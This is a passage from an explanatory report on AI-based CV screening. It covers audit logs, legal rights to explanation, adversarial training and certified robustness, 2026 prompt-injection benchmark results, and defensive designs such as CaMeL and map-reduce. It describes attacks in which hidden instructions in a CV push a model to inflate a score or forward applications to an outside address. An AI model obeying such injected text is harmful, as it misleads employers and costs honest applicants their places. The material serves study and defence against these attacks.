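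This weakness matters less in the redesigned service, because the rules award the right points if the quoted line shows that the applicant has the skill, regardless of how the model selected it.

### Keeping a log

The redesigned service should store the uploaded file, the completed form, the version of the rules, the letter and any staff changes, in addition to what the black-box recorder described earlier keeps. An engineer can then check each stage separately. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) takes this approach with research systems in which several AI agents work on one report. It samples roughly 200 sentences from each type of agent and measures how often each type makes citation mistakes. The employer could likewise take 200 CVs and count the errors in text extraction and in the forms.

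A log records what happened but not why. It can show that a recruiter advanced an applicant who scored 58, and any reason the recruiter entered, but the recruiter may have written that reason to justify a choice made on other grounds. The log also cannot show why the model found no database experience.

Rerunning the model may not help reproduce a past decision, because the supplier may have changed the model. Simpson and colleagues saw results change under the same model name, so a name in the log doesn't reliably identify the model that read the CV. The employer can detect these changes by regularly rerunning a fixed set of test CVs. Part of the decision is still reproducible, because anyone can apply the old rules to the stored form and get 66 again.

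### What the law accepts as an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice considered the case of a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her indicated very good credit, and the company told her only that it had weighted certain data about her equally.

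Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to fully automated decisions with significant effects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice held that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. For a credit profile, it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

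The Court of Justice treats access to the data as a separate right, so an applicant can check the facts on the form without an explanation of the logic. An organisation that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page sets out a further right under the EU AI Act. It covers decisions that organisations base on the output of certain high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Anyone who believes such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one can apply even when a person makes the final decision.

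Article 86 doesn't define the "main elements". *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a non-binding manual by the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center for the Austrian government, recommends giving the input data, the main criteria and their weights, a rough account of how the system works, and whether a person could correct its output. An employer can read the weights from a table of points, but not from a language model that returns a single number. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

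In the United States, lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, they can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. *Comment for 1002.9*, official commentary from the consumer finance regulator (CFPB), adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. If the applicant failed at one stage of a process, the reasons must come from that stage. A lender that automatically rejects someone because of a single fact, such as bankruptcy, must name that fact.

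Under the commentary, a lender can also choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose a lender used the screening service's points, and those people averaged 24 for skills and 17 for experience. An applicant with 20 and 16 would be 4 points short on skills and 1 point short on experience, so skills would be the main reason. For an additive model, this subtraction gives the Shapley values relative to that group, and it needs no special software.

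The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) addressed lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons for their decisions. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but Regulation B still requires lenders to give specific reasons. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes that took effect in July 2026, none of which concerns this duty.

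Whether an organisation can meet these requirements without an algorithmic explanation method depends largely on how it designed the system.

| Requirement | Facts and written rules | One score from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR explanation | Yes. The rules show the procedure and what would have changed the result. | Probably not. Staff would have to rescore edited CVs to find what would have changed the result. |
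| Article 86 | Yes. The letter gives the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. | In part. Staff can describe the AI's role, but identifying the main elements probably requires tests of the model. |
| US reasons for credit denial | Yes. The lender can compare points. | Probably not. The lender has no points for each factor and must find out which ones mattered. |

A language model's written reasons are not enough by themselves. The EU court requires an explanation to give the principles "actually applied", and the US commentary requires it to give the factors "actually considered or scored". An organisation that relies on the model's reasons must therefore first test whether they reflect how the decision was made.

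## Training models to resist evasion

Checks for hidden text don't catch an instruction written in ordinary black type, so whether it misleads the scoring model depends largely on how engineers trained that model. Most methods of training models to resist evasion come from image recognition, where the input and the attacker's changes are both numbers, and their guarantees apply only partly to text.

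### Why small changes can fool a model

A linear scorer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the scorer rates a CV on 1,000 features, such as how prominent certain terms are. Each feature is on a scale from 0 to 1, and none of this CV's values is close to either end. Every weight is +0.2 or −0.2 points. The CV scores 66, 4 points below the cut-off.

Now let someone change each feature by at most ε = 0.02, or 2% of the scale. Changing one feature moves the score by only 0.004 points. But if every feature with a positive weight goes up and every feature with a negative weight goes down, all the shifts push the score the same way:

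largest change in score = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₀₀₀|) = 0.02 × 200 = 4 points

The applicant now reaches 70, although no single feature has changed noticeably. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.13 points (0.004 × √1,000), so a tester who tried only random changes would think the scorer was stable. With 100 times as many features, the effect of random changes grows tenfold and the worst case grows a hundredfold.

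Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in 2015 that a neural network, though not linear overall, behaves almost linearly close to any given input. Near that input, the gradient, a list of how fast the output changes with each input number, takes the place of a linear model's weights. Even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so changes too small for a person to notice can add up and change the network's answer.

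### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to make its average loss, a measure of how wrong it is, as small as possible on the training cases. Adversarial training uses the loss after the worst allowed change instead. Madry and colleagues gave it this form in 2018:

minimise over θ: the average of [ the maximum, over allowed changes δ, of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training case, y is its correct answer, and δ is a change that stays within the threat model, for example at most ε in each number. The engineer can't calculate the maximum exactly for a neural network and has to search for it:

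1. Take a training case and keep the model's parameters fixed.
2. Calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in each input number.
3. Move each number slightly in the direction that raises the loss, without going beyond ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, perhaps ten times.
5. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered case, then go on to the next case.

For a linear scorer, the maximum can be calculated exactly. Suppose scorer A puts a suitable applicant 10 points above the cut-off, and its absolute weights add up to 200. Scorer B puts the same applicant only 8 points above, but its absolute weights add up to 50. With ε = 0.02, the worst change lowers the applicant's score by 4 points under A (0.02 × 200) and 1 point under B (0.02 × 50). The applicant is then 6 points above the cut-off under A and 7 under B, so adversarial training would favour B, whereas ordinary training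 would favour A.

Each step of the search takes about as much computing as one ordinary update, so ten steps and an update take roughly 11 times as much, and a one-day training run becomes an 11-day run. Engineers can use a single search step, which only about doubles the computing, but the resulting model sometimes resists that weak search and fails against a longer one.

The model also learns to resist only the kind of change that the search covers. If the engineer allows only small changes in colour, the training gives no particular protection against a rotated picture. Even within the allowed range, the search can miss the worst case.

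### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a proof for each individual prediction. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that it could work for large pictures. The engineer adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each, and takes the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve), and its standard deviation σ sets its strength. If the top answer has a probability of at least p under this noise, and p is above one half, no change smaller than this radius can alter the smoothed answer:

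radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

A share p of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 0.64.

The proof considers the least favourable model that gives the top answer with probability p. In such a model, a flat boundary separates the top answer from the others and lies directly in the path of the change. The boundary must be 0.64 away, because only then does 90% of the noise fall on the near side. After a change of length r towards it, the probability of the top answer is

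Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations back into a share. The probability is 75% after a change of 0.3, 61% after 0.5, and 50% after 0.64, where another answer could take over. Every other model with the same p does at least as well, so the engineer doesn't need to know anything about the network's internals.

Nobody can calculate p exactly, so the engineer estimates a lower bound by sampling. If 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies give the same answer, p is at least 0.90 with 99.9% confidence. This takes 10,000 runs of the model for one certificate. Even if every copy agrees, σ = 0.5 gives a radius of only 1.23 with 1,000 copies and 1.91 with 100,000.

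More noise doesn't always increase the radius, because it also makes the copies harder for the model to recognise. A model that gives its top answer with probability 0.99 at σ = 0.25 has a radius of 0.58. If the probability falls to 0.7 at σ = 1, the radius is 0.52. Engineers therefore usually train the model on noisy examples, and they have to choose a noise level that leaves the picture recognisable.

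The certificate covers only the stability of the answer, which may be wrong. It applies to the majority vote, not to a single run of the original model. The radius is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input numbers. In a picture with 3,072 colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 allows every value to change by about 3 steps out of 255. The image ranking described earlier allows 8 steps, so this certificate would not cover its attacks.

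A certificate derived by adding noise covers only small numerical changes, so it does not cover an applicant adding a paragraph to a CV. An engineer could instead delete random words and derive a different certificate, perhaps that changing any three words cannot alter the verdict. That certificate would still not cover the added paragraph or the software that extracts the text.

### What resistance costs in ordinary accuracy

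Adversarially trained models usually make more mistakes on unaltered inputs. *Does simple trump complex?*, a 2025 comparison of training methods, calls this the accuracy-robustness trade-off. *VanillaBench* measures it for 186 models by comparing them with ordinary ones. The image tests CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. *VanillaBench*'s figures for the most robust model on each test are below.

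| Test and allowed change per colour value | Robust model, unaltered pictures | Robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps of 255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps of 255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4 steps of 255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Some of the gap arises because the best ordinary models also have better architectures. For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* could match all 30 robust models with ordinary models of the same architecture, and the robust ones were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. The study appeared in July 2026, but the newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so the figures don't cover later models. The gap between the average robust ImageNet model and the best ordinary one fell from 25 points in 2019 to under 14 in 2024.

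Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an ordinary ImageNet model gets every attacked picture wrong, which is close to what usually happens. With the accuracies in the table, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter more than about 16% of the pictures. If they alter 1%, a mistake caused by an attack has to be about 19 times as harmful as an ordinary one to justify the robust model. The robust model may also lose more accuracy for some groups than for others, which matters for fairness.

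Experiments since 2025 show the same trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack within a single method. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares two versions of the ReBAT training method, using a small network on CIFAR-10. Training against larger changes to the images raised accuracy under attack from 50.7% to 50.9% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6%. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), increasing a safety margin in training also raised accuracy under attack and lowered ordinary accuracy. With a small margin, ordinary accuracy fell only slightly, but the model lost much of its resistance to attack.

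A better training method can improve both ordinary and robust accuracy. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) introduces a different loss for adversarial training and compares it with TRADES, an established method. On CIFAR-100, a large network trained with the new loss gained 2.5 points in ordinary accuracy and 1.1 points in robust accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a higher average of the two accuracies than nine related methods achieved on the same images. Both comparisons come from the developers of the new methods, who may have tuned their own more carefully. They still suggest that some of the measured drop in accuracy came from imperfect training and was avoidable.

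### Two explanations for the trade-off

One explanation is that some features predict well but are fragile. Suppose a model has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that gives the right answer 90% of the time. It also has 100 weak features that average +0.2 for suitable applicants and −0.2 for unsuitable ones. Each weak feature varies independently around its average, with a standard deviation of 1. Each weak feature alone is right only 58% of the time, but the average of all 100 is right 97.7% of the time.

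If an attacker can shift each feature by 0.4, the weak features of an unsuitable applicant look exactly like those of a suitable one, and the accuracy of predictions based on them falls to 2.3%. The strong feature stays reliable because a shift of 0.4 can't turn −1 into +1. A model that resists this attacker must therefore ignore the weak features and is limited to 90% accuracy, however much data it learns from. According to *VanillaBench*, a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and others found that this trade-off is inherent rather than a result of poor training.

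In hiring, for example, the name of a specialised software tool on a CV may be a good sign of experience among honest applicants, but anyone can fake it by typing the name.

The other explanation is that models are trained on too little data. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 features matter, each with a weight of 0.1, but a small training set leaves the other 990 with accidental weights of about 0.01. If a typical feature value is 1 or −1, the contributions from these 990 features mostly cancel and distort an ordinary input's score by about 0.3. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.1 can choose the direction of each shift so that their effects add up, which moves the score by about 0.99 through the 990 irrelevant features but only 0.1 through the ten that matter.

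Accidental weights shrink roughly with the square root of the number of training cases, so four times as much data would halve this weakness. With too little data, the training can't separate accidental weights from useful ones, so it suppresses both and ordinary accuracy falls. On this account, enough data would remove most of the trade-off.

The image results are inconclusive. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training pictures, so CIFAR-10 has 5,000 per class and CIFAR-100 has 500. The average gap between robust models and the best ordinary one is 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 29 on CIFAR-100, as we would expect if a shortage of data widened it. But CIFAR-100's classes also resemble one another more closely, so a model may need fragile details to tell them apart.

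People easily recognise the altered pictures, which shows that images have features that are both accurate and robust. Similar evidence is missing for CVs, because a recruiter can't detect a well-written false claim from the page either. An engineer can investigate by training on increasing amounts of data. If the gap keeps narrowing, more data is worth collecting. If it levels off, the employer has to decide how much accuracy to give up or find information that is harder to fake, such as a supervised work test.

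### Teaching a language model to separate instructions from data

Although a language model receives the designer's instructions and the CV as one text, developers can train it to treat the two differently. For the screening service, the training could work like this:

1. Software places reserved markers around the designer's instructions and around the CV. It deletes any copies of those markers from the uploaded text, so that an applicant can't imitate them.
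2. Engineers take CVs whose correct scores they know and insert instructions that conflict with the designer's.
3. They pair each altered CV with two responses. The preferred one gives the score that the CV deserved without the inserted text, and the other obeys the insertion.
4. Training makes the preferred response more probable and the other less so.
5. The engineers mix in harmless cases, such as a CV that mentions writing safety instructions, so that the model doesn't become suspicious of ordinary content.

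Many developers extend this to an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of who may direct the model. The designer's system prompt usually ranks above the user's messages, and documents rank below both. The model follows a lower-ranking instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher one. It also has to learn that a user can authorize the instructions in a document, for example by asking the model to complete a form by following its printed directions.

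This is adversarial training with text in place of numbers. The engineer still wants the model to behave well on the worst allowed input, but the allowed inputs now include any passage an applicant could write. No ε limits them, and a search can cover only a tiny fraction of them. The model therefore learns from the examples that people or automated testers have found, and nobody can give it a certificate like the one for pictures.

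The separation is also learned. The markers indicate which text is data, but nothing in the network blocks that text from influencing the response. The network could not block it, because the contents of the CV have to affect the score. Training must teach the model to use the applicant's experience while ignoring the applicant's commands. This training does nothing about skill lists or invented jobs that contain no command.

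### Prompt-injection rates in 2026

Developers publish test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark has 37 scenarios in which a model writes code, uses software tools or operates a computer through its screen. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from public competitions, favouring those that worked on several models. If successful, the attacks would cause serious harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment.

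| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with a rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The test conditions differed. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection but with filters that pass some sensitive requests to an older model. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have included extra protection.

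*GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT company ctsd, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a failure rate of 8.5% for indirect injections, which arrive through documents, emails or web pages. Its figure for Claude Opus 5 is 4.8%, the same as Gray Swan's rate within 15 attempts, so the Astra figure probably comes from that test too. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports OpenAI's October results for GPT-6 Sol, which withstood 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones. About 1 in 35 indirect attacks, the kind the screening service faces, therefore succeeded.

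Rates from different dates aren't always comparable, even when the benchmark has the same name. When Anthropic released Opus 5, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 4.8% in the September card. Between the two, the reported benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Gray Swan began testing with the filters switched on, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model became weaker.

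Defences that do well against a fixed list of known attacks often do much worse against attackers who adapt to them. Anthropic therefore also reports tests with attacks developed on its own models. In the coding and computer tests, the attacker had practised on the test scenarios and made 200 attempts at each. In the browsing test, it made 10 attempts at each scenario, using attacks first developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The table gives the results for Claude Fable 5.1.

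| Task | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | Successful attempts with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer screen | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% |
| Web browsing | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |

The added safeguards check incoming text for injections, and in the browsing test they also block dangerous actions. Anthropic describes the coding tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, since a real attacker rarely knows the exact task or gets 200 attempts unnoticed. But the two coding rows use the same model and 40 scenarios, so the difference between 9% and 57% comes from the attacker, and a low rate is evidence only about attackers as capable as the one tested.

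Unexpectedly, a filter meant to prevent misuse in cybersecurity also contributed to the high coding rates. In the stronger test, it passed about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through that model, and nearly nine in ten of the requests it handled led to a successful attack. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. Users' protection therefore depended on both models. The difference between the models is strong evidence that newer training helps, though the filter may have sent the more dangerous requests to the older model.

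Results for screen-based tasks have improved quickly. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that, without added safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in that setting succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. In September, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2 of 14 scenarios (14%), with 200 attempts per scenario. The two tests may have used different scenarios and attackers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor in November.

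None of these rates measures how often an instruction in a CV would raise its score. The tests count harmful actions, and a model that refuses to leak data might still give a CV five extra points because it contains a command to praise the applicant. The number of attempts is also hard to define in hiring, because one applicant may apply only once for a given job, but thousands of applicants can share wording that worked elsewhere.

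An employer should therefore run its own test by scoring CVs with and without inserted instructions and counting how often the insertion lifts a score over the cut-off. If none of 300 varied insertions succeeds, the employer can be about 95% confident that the success rate for insertions of that kind is below 1%. The employer must also test any older model that the supplier may substitute, and repeat the test when the supplier changes the model. The permissions that the service gives the model determine what any insertions that still succeed can do.

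## Designing systems that withstand evasion

Some hostile inputs will mislead a model however well engineers train it. The rest of the system determines how hard these inputs are to produce and how much damage they can do.

### What real attackers do

Adversarial training prepares a model for an attacker who uses its gradient to find the most damaging small change to an input. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that people who attack deployed systems use much simpler tactics, and that security staff have therefore given low priority to the defences researchers study.

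In 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues reported that they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also examined data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the company's detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades.

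This sample could easily miss a skilled attacker, because a page that fooled the detector completely would have been confidently labelled "harmless" and never reached the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't yet prove their claim. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for systems that detect network intrusions, because outsiders can neither see the model's gradients nor query it freely. But it relies partly on Apruzzese's work, so it adds little independent evidence. The claim does fit the real CVs that Zhang and colleagues studied, where most of the hidden text was just a list of skills or made-up experience.

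If attackers choose the method that works with the least effort, designers should ask how much effort each method takes. Researchers usually measure this in queries, the number of times an attacker has to try the model. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. Counting queries therefore misses the time people spend, which has probably fallen since then because language models can now do some of the work.

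### Making evasion cost more than it earns

An employer can start with information that is expensive to fake. Suppose an invented skill raises an applicant's chance of an interview from 10% to 30%, and the applicant values an interview at €500. The lie is worth €100 and costs nothing. If the skill counts only after a supervised test, the applicant might have to pay a stand-in €300, which is more than the lie is worth. The employer can limit its own expense by testing only the 20 highest-scoring applicants.

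Query limits stop people from finding a weakness by trial and error. If each altered CV has an independent 2% chance of undeservedly passing the cut-off, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 87%. Allowing one application per person per job removes most of that advantage. The limit is weaker if the service uses a public language model, because applicants can rent the same model and test altered CVs on it before applying.

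Independent checks force an attacker to solve several problems at once. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block bulk attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. Because the result is delayed and depends on several layers, a spammer can't easily tell which change affected it.

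Extra layers add little if they all rely on the same evidence, just as a second language model adds little if it shares the first one's errors. A second model that reads the same CV will probably miss the same invented job, whereas a call to the former employer provides different evidence.

Some cases should go to a person, as the uncertain phishing pages did. Reviewing 9,000 pages a month at two minutes each takes 300 hours, so the screening service needs a narrow rule for choosing which cases to refer. A model's uncertainty is a poor way to detect evasion, since a successful attack can leave the model's confidence high. The service could instead refer an application when the words in the file differ from those visible on the page, or when a certificate number doesn't match the issuer's records. Recruiters could still misjudge the applications they receive.

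### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

These measures make evasion rarer. A language model that can send email or change files also needs limits on what a successful prompt injection can do.

In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. One plans and uses tools but never receives untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in this design. If the planner requests an email address from the reading model, an attacker's text can influence which address it returns, and the planner then sends a document to the wrong person even though its plan is sound. The DeepMind researchers' system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and also tracks where each piece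 of data came from.

Suppose a recruiter asks an assistant built this way to summarise application 412 and email the summary to the hiring manager. The planning model might write this program:

```
cv      = read_cv(412)
summary = reader("Summarise the experience in this CV", cv)
manager = look_up_in_directory("hiring manager, backend")
send_email(to=manager, body=summary)
```

1. The planning model receives the recruiter's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the CV. It writes the whole program, in a restricted form of the Python programming language, before anything runs.
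2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It stores the CV's text under the name `cv` and never shows it to the planner.
3. The reading model receives the CV and returns a summary. It has no tools, so all it can do is return text.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value made from other values inherits their restrictions.
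5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter compares the tags with rules that the employer has written. One rule might be that an email can go only to someone who may read everything in it.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains how such tags combine. If the recruiter, the hiring manager and the head of personnel may read a CV, and the head of personnel and the payroll office may read salary notes, then only the head of personnel may read a text that draws on both.

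Suppose the CV contains a hidden instruction to forward every application to an outside address. The reading model might repeat the instruction in its summary, but no line of the program forwards applications, and the planner never receives the summary. If the recruiter had asked the assistant to email the address on the CV, that address would carry a tag showing it came from the applicant. The interpreter could then block the email or hold it for the recruiter's approval.

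The design also improves privacy. Reading CVs is easier than planning, so a smaller model on the employer's own computers can do it, and the company that supplies the planner never receives the CVs.

### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the main guarantee control-flow integrity, which means that the system takes only actions that appear in a plan made from trusted information. Untrusted text can affect which branch of the plan runs, for example "if the CV lists a phone number, call; otherwise send an email", but it can't add a branch. The employer's data rules then restrict what data each permitted action may send and to whom.

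This holds for any wording an attacker might invent, unlike the measured success rates of trained models. Willison writes that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

The guarantee holds only if the recruiter's request, the planner and the tools are trustworthy and the tags and rules are correct. For example, if a recruiter pastes part of a CV into the request, the planner receives text the applicant wrote. The guarantee also doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, such as a planner that misinterprets the request.

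This protection also doesn't automatically extend to a service made of several agents, each with its own models and tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that one protected agent could include text from an untrusted source in a request to another, whose planner would then treat the text as coming from its user. They prove, under mild assumptions, that any such hierarchy of agents has this problem if at least one tool returns untrusted data. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner can refer to the data by name but can't read it.

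The tests of these designs used a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. AgentDojo is a standard set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. Each figure is the share of 949 attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
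| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The tests used no rules on data, so the improvement came only from separating planning from reading. GPT-5.5 resisted all of the benchmark's attacks without help, so the attacks are too weak to show a benefit for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result does not show immunity, because attackers who adapt have succeeded against every leading model in a large test.

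### How many tasks the protection costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how much useful work CaMeL prevents on a second benchmark of 112 multi-step professional tasks, with no attacks. Putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also helped create CaMeL.

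*SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a rival design, reports less favourable results for an adapted version of CaMeL on the original AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The set-up may partly explain CaMeL's low score. The planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, and Peters-Gill and colleagues got reasonable results only after adding the exact output format to every tool's description.

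Other losses are harder to avoid. CaMeL can't carry out a request such as "do whatever the hiring manager's email asks", because the steps are in text that the planner isn't allowed to read. Work on a computer screen is also difficult, since what to click next depends on what appears. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner prepares in advance for many possible screens. The average plan contained about 40 branches, compared with 4 for AgentDojo tasks. With isolation, leading commercial models kept at most 57% of their original performance, though some smaller open models improved.

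Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, think such comparisons exaggerate the loss in performance. They put the loss from designs of this kind at up to 30% of completed tasks on AgentDojo, but point out that the unprotected agents in the comparison act without asking anyone, while agents in real products typically need a person's approval before doing anything consequential. They therefore counted the tasks that agents could finish with no approvals. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3%. FIDES, a Microsoft design similar to CaMeL, finished 50.1% because it had to ask only when an action broke a rule. Their own system, Prudentia, which tells the planner the rules so that it can avoid breaking them, finished 59.1%.

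The right comparison depends on what the employer would otherwise do. CaMeL or a similar design saves recruiters work if they now approve every email, but if the employer was going to let an agent act alone, the design makes the agent more secure but removes some of its functions.

### Simpler patterns

Many services don't need a planner that writes programs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that untrusted text, once a model has read it, must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

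| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any request that the list doesn't cover |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | Choosing steps in the light of what it reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and a further step combines the answers | Tasks that require reading documents together |
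| Dual LLM | A planner handles named values whose contents only a second model reads | Plans that depend on the contents |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | The same, and the planner must write correct code |
| Context minimisation | The service deletes the user's words once it has turned them into a formal request | Replies that take account of the user's exact words |

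Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They recommend building each agent for a single application and combining design patterns. They support the patterns with case studies rather than measurements, but their main claims follow from how the parts of the system connect.

In one case study, a CV screening assistant in its simplest form gives one model all the CVs and asks it for the best candidates. A single CV can then affect how the model judges every candidate, for instance if it contains an instruction to ignore people who worked for a certain company. With map-reduce, an isolated model reads each CV, so an instruction in one CV never reaches the model that reads another. Each model returns a few predefined facts or a score, and ordinary software ranks the results.

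### A score from 1 to 5

Suppose the screening service adopts this pattern, and the component that reads CVs can return only a whole number from 1 to 5. Software rejects anything else. The component has no access to email or to other applicants' files. A hidden instruction, however sophisticated, can change only which of the five numbers the component returns.

An attack can still raise the applicant's own score from 2 to 5. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this, noting that an applicant could also raise their rank by sending an especially good-looking CV. That is a fair reply if the aim is to protect the company's data, but it is less convincing for an employer that wants to interview the right people, because places are limited. If the recruiter reads 20 CVs and five come from unsuitable applicants who cheated their way in, five other people have lost their chance. A security test that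 counts only forbidden actions would miss these attacks.

Restricting the model's outputs and permissions therefore limits the consequences of an attack, but it can't ensure a correct judgement, because an undeserved 5 looks exactly like a deserved one. For that, the employer needs a model that resists injection, evidence that is hard to fake, and checks that don't depend on the CV. Similarly, in the tests by Foerster and colleagues, isolation stopped hostile text from adding actions, but false information about the screen could still lead the system to choose the wrong branch.

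The harm a wrong judgement can cause depends on what the service does with it. If a score of 5 only sends the CV to a recruiter, the recruiter may notice that the experience doesn't support the score. But if the service automatically emails a job offer to anyone who scores 5, an attacker can get an offer sent without having access to the email system.

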